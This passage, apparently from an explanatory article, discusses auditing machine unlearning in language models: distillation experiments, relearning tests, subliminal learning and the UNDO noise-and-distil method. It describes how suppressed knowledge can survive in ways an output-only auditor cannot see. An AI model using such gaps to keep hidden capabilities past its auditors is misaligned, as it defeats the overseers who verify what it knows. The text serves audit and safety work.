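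In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model until their outputs were nearly identical, even on Korean text. They did the same with a model that started from random weights. An auditor who saw only the outputs could not have told the two imitators apart. But when the researchers trained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference model, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the reference model.

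Distillation gave less clear-cut results when the teacher was an unlearned model instead of a perfect reference model, but it still made relearning much slower. It worked less well when the original unlearning had been poor. The student can also pick up any knowledge that the teacher's probabilities still reveal, and Shone and Dunlap often found such knowledge in the probabilities of the unlearned models they studied. An auditor should therefore test those probabilities before the developer distils the teacher.

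The auditor also has to check the text used for distillation. Lee and colleagues used unlabelled training data, so the developer doesn't have to find every document in the category. But the student then processes text from the category, even though it learns to copy the teacher's suppressed response and not the text itself, so the developer can't claim that the student was never exposed to the material.

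Finally, the auditor has to confirm that the student started from random weights, for instance with a committed seed. Otherwise the student may inherit the hidden knowledge directly from its starting weights. The evidence for subliminal learning is also strongest when the student and teacher share a starting point.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, although many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

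θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. But with α = 0.6, the student still starts with 40% of every old weight. The auditor can't assume that 40% is too little to preserve the knowledge, so they have to run a relearning test on the finished model.
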